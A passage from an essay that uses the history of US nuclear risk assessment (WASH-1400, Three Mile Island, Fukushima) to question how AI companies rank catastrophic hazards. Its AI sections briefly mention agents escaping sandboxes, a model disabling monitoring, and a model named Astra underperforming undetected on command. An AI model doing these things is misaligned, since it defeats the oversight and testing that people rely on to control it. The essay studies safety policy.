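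The objection applies to other slow harms too. Another expert wrote that AI-enabled scams had already passed the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, millions of ordinary frauds could together be a catastrophe, even though none of them would justify delaying a model. OpenAI's framework uses a similar dollar threshold but also requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and the American state laws count only damage from a single incident. Some of the gap between the experts' ranking and the official lists may therefore come from different definitions of catastrophe rather than different predictions.

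The expert's point is a good reason not to equate a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from unemployment with a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths. It is a much weaker reason to discount the concern about weapons, because a million deaths would be a catastrophe however much AI had improved the economy.

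## Nuclear reactors: how an industry revised its ranking of hazards

American nuclear power has a long enough history to show what an industry learns over decades, while the oldest AI frameworks date only from 2023. In the 1970s, engineers found that they had given too much weight to one kind of accident and too little to several others, and their regulator spent the next 25 years acting on that finding. Because this is a single industry with unusually good records, it illustrates how a ranking of hazards can improve but not how often that happens. Much of the story also comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has an interest in telling it as a success.

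### The large pipe break

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it always needs cooling. In the usual American designs, the cooling water is at 50 to 100 times the pressure in a car tyre. If a large pipe breaks, some of the water flashes to steam and escapes, and the fuel can melt unless emergency pumps quickly replace the lost water.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, could not calculate how likely this was and relied on engineering judgement. *WASH-1400*, an NRC history (Bartel 2016), explains that designers had to plan for a set of "credible" accidents, which included a loss of outside power but not a meteor strike. For research reactors, the worst credible accident was a sudden surge in the nuclear reaction. Commercial designs limited how fast the reaction could speed up, so by the early 1960s a major pipe break had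 replaced the surge as the worst credible accident, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an undated online history. Doubts about whether emergency cooling would work, which the NRC traces to a test reactor in Idaho, kept attention on large breaks into the 1970s.

The regulators had chosen the large pipe break mainly for its severity, much as AI companies chose biological weapons. It was natural to assume that a plant able to survive a large break could also survive a small one.

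### Multiplying along a chain

Engineers had been trying to calculate the odds of a disaster since 1953. Some experts asked for estimates for a 1957 AEC study refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that it could be known. In 1965 a contractor estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a reactor as between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a catastrophe. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not publish the study for which the contractor made these estimates.

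In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. He thought that faster computers, a growing body of operating data and better methods now made the calculation possible, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. His team of about 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, the first full example of what engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment. The team worked roughly as follows:

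1. Choose an event that could start an accident, such as a pipe break.
2. List the safety systems that should respond, and trace what happens if each one works or fails. Each path through this "event tree" is a possible accident.
3. Estimate how often each system fails. If whole systems have failed too rarely to count, break them down into pumps, valves and human actions that have failed often enough. This breakdown is a "fault tree".
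4. Multiply the probabilities along each path.
5. Compare the paths by their probability and by how much radioactive material they would release.

One path began when a plant lost power from the grid, which happened about once every five years (a probability of 0.2 a year). The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators would then fail about 1.5 times in 10,000. The operators would fail to restore outside power within an hour about one time in five. The chance of the whole chain was therefore

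0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 a year,

or about one in 170,000. Nobody had seen this accident, but the team could estimate its probability from smaller failures that people had seen.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures works only if the failures are independent. In this plant, some of the backup pumps relied on diesel generators, one of which served two reactors. If the grid failed, that generator could supply only one of them. The team calculated that the backup system was almost four times as likely to fail without grid power as with it, and used the higher figure. They worked hard to find such shared causes, because missing one could make an accident look far less likely than it was.

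### Small leaks and ordinary disturbances

The table gives the team's estimates for one of the two reactors they studied, a pressurised-water reactor in Virginia.

| How the accident starts | Chance of the start, per year | Chance that it starts and melts the core, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large break, over 6 inches across | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in a million |
| Medium break, 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in a million |
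| Small leak, half an inch to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 in a million |
| Loss of grid power | 1 in 5 | 6 in a million |

A small leak was ten times as likely as a large break and, once started, almost as likely to melt the core. Preparing a plant for a large break did not prepare it for a small leak. A large break lets the pressure fall, so low-pressure pumps can refill the reactor. With a small leak, the pressure stays high and the plant needs a different set of pumps, which were not much more reliable.

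Ordinary disturbances mattered because they were common. The second reactor, a boiling-water design in Pennsylvania, was expected to shut down about ten times a year. Even if the systems that remove leftover heat failed only 1.6 times per million shutdowns, 16 cores would melt per million years of operation.

Across both designs, the team estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. People had often quoted a figure of one in a million. The NRC study attributes the difference to small leaks and disturbances.

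Small-leak accidents were the most likely, but they were not the most harmful. In most of them, the molten core would sink into the ground and most of the radioactive material would stay there. The team worried more about two valves in the Virginia plant. If both failed, coolant would carry radioactive material outside the protective building. The yearly chance was only about 4 in a million, but this failure accounted for most of the risk of a very large release. Testing the valves monthly would make it about 20 times less likely. A regulator who looked only at likelihood would have put small leaks first and might have missed a cheap way to reduce the risk of a worse accident.

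### Criticism and Three Mile Island

The calculations rested on weak data. American commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 years combined, so the team used failure rates from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. Most of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100, and a few by a factor of 1,000.

The executive summary sounded much more confident, stating that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteor was. After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Hal Lewis. In 1978 the panel praised the method and agreed that regulators had neglected small leaks, disturbances and human error. But it found that the team had understated the uncertainty, assumed unrealistically good evacuations and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and operators' mistakes. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its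 endorsement of the summary.

Two months later, on 28 March, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The pumps that normally supplied one of its cooling circuits had stopped, and the backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, while the control panel showed it as closed. As coolant escaped through the valve, the operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed. There was no major release of dangerous radiation.

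An ordinary disturbance had become a small leak, the kind of accident the study had moved up the ranking. The NRC blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident". This is fair with regard to the ranking, but Bartel points out that Rasmussen's team had not foreseen the operators' mistake and had studied a reactor from a different manufacturer.

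The accident gave less support to the study's estimate of the overall risk. By 1979 the country's commercial reactors had run for a combined 400 years or so. If each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a melted core per year, the probability of an accident by then was only about 2 per cent. At the top of the team's range, it was about 11 per cent. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it suggests that the team was better at ranking accidents than at estimating how often they would happen.

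The NRC then put much more emphasis on operator training, small equipment failures and plants' operating histories. Other changes took longer. In 1975 Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, but the NRC did not make a rule about it until 1988. In 1995 it adopted a general policy of using probabilistic methods, and in 1998 it told plants how to use them to support licence changes.

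The industry's ranking of hazards became more accurate during these years, and it also grew longer. The NRC added small leaks, total power loss and human error to its list of concerns, and took fire much more seriously after a 1975 blaze at an Alabama plant damaged more than 1,600 cables. A major break in the cooling system lost its special importance, but Bartel still includes it among the accidents that designers had to plan for in 2016.

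### Fukushima

Rasmussen's team also considered tidal waves. Designers of American coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves they could expect, so the team judged the risk "negligible".

In March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan. Emergency power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant still worked after the earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled it, and three reactor cores melted.

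The team had understood how a loss of power could melt a core. Robert Budnitz, who had served under Lewis, said in 2015 that it had missed no important accident sequences. But a single wave can disable several defences at once. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every five years, and its backup fails one time in 5,000 for unrelated reasons. The plant would lose both about once in 25,000 years. If a wave large enough to disable both also comes once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose both about once in 960 years, nearly always because of the wave.

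Fukushima shows how much the study's use of the word "negligible" depended on designers having guessed the largest wave correctly. The study covered only American plants, so the disaster doesn't prove it was wrong about them. According to Bartel, the NRC had analysed events of this kind at American plants by 1990, but that did not prevent the disaster in Japan.

AI companies face a similar problem when they rely on several layers of protection. OpenAI now expects other safeguards to help if a sandbox fails. But a model that can hack its way out of the sandbox may also be able to disable the monitoring, so multiplying the two failure rates would understate the chance that both fail.

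### What made learning possible

Rasmussen's study came after years of reactor operation. In 1953 engineers had neither the methods nor the data for a study like it. AI companies can already count small failures, such as agents escaping, but those counts are of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Rasmussen's team knew which systems had to fail before a leaking pipe led to a melted core, whereas there is no agreed list of the steps by which an escaped AI agent could cause a million deaths, and nobody has failure rates for most of the plausible steps.

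Shared data also helped the nuclear industry, because valves in chemical plants are similar enough to those in reactors that their failures are informative. AI companies publish much less about their failures, and Anthropic found its breaches of other organisations only when it looked for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Testing a pump also doesn't change how often it fails, whereas OpenAI's Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when told to do so.

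The third advantage was that reactors changed slowly. Engineers began designing the two reactors that Rasmussen's team studied in 1966, and the team thought its results would still be roughly right for the first 100 plants, the last of which would open in about 1981. An AI company may replace its best model several times in the time such a study takes. A failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, though some general lessons do.

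Finally, the NRC could compel plants to change, although it took 13 years to make them address total power loss. American state laws on AI, by contrast, mostly hold a company to the framework it wrote itself. This leaves the company in something like the AEC's old position, promoting a technology while judging its safety, a conflict that led Congress to abolish the AEC in 1974.

### Decades and crashes

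When the first scaling policies appeared in 2023, their supporters said that companies would raise their standards over time. One critic asked for an example of any industry that had done this within five years. The critic said that aviation had raised its standards, but over decades and after many crashes, and that if the plan relied on large accidents or on AI developing slowly, its supporters should say so.

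Karnofsky replied that industry-wide standards often take years to revise but that a single company can usually move faster. He was right about the speed, since Anthropic went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 of its policy in less than three years. But a company can rewrite its policy quickly without learning more about which hazards are worst.

An industry doesn't always need a disaster to learn, which partly answers the critic. Rasmussen's team improved the ranking of hazards in three years, before the core of any American commercial reactor of the type they studied had melted. But the team could draw on two decades of reactor analysis, and it took a disaster to make the NRC act on much of what they found.

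Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that AI institutions can learn the way older ones did. Nuclear safety and similar fields built trust and shared procedures over decades. AI harms cross the boundaries between categories, and the potential damage is growing while the time to respond shrinks, so waiting to learn from failures may be too dangerous. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. Officials could compare the plans, look for gaps and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

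This argument is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested such a registry. A registry would probably help people respond to an accident, and it could expose some shared weaknesses before one happened. It would do less to improve the ranking of hazards, because a drill can show that two companies' plans conflict but not how often the companies will need those plans.
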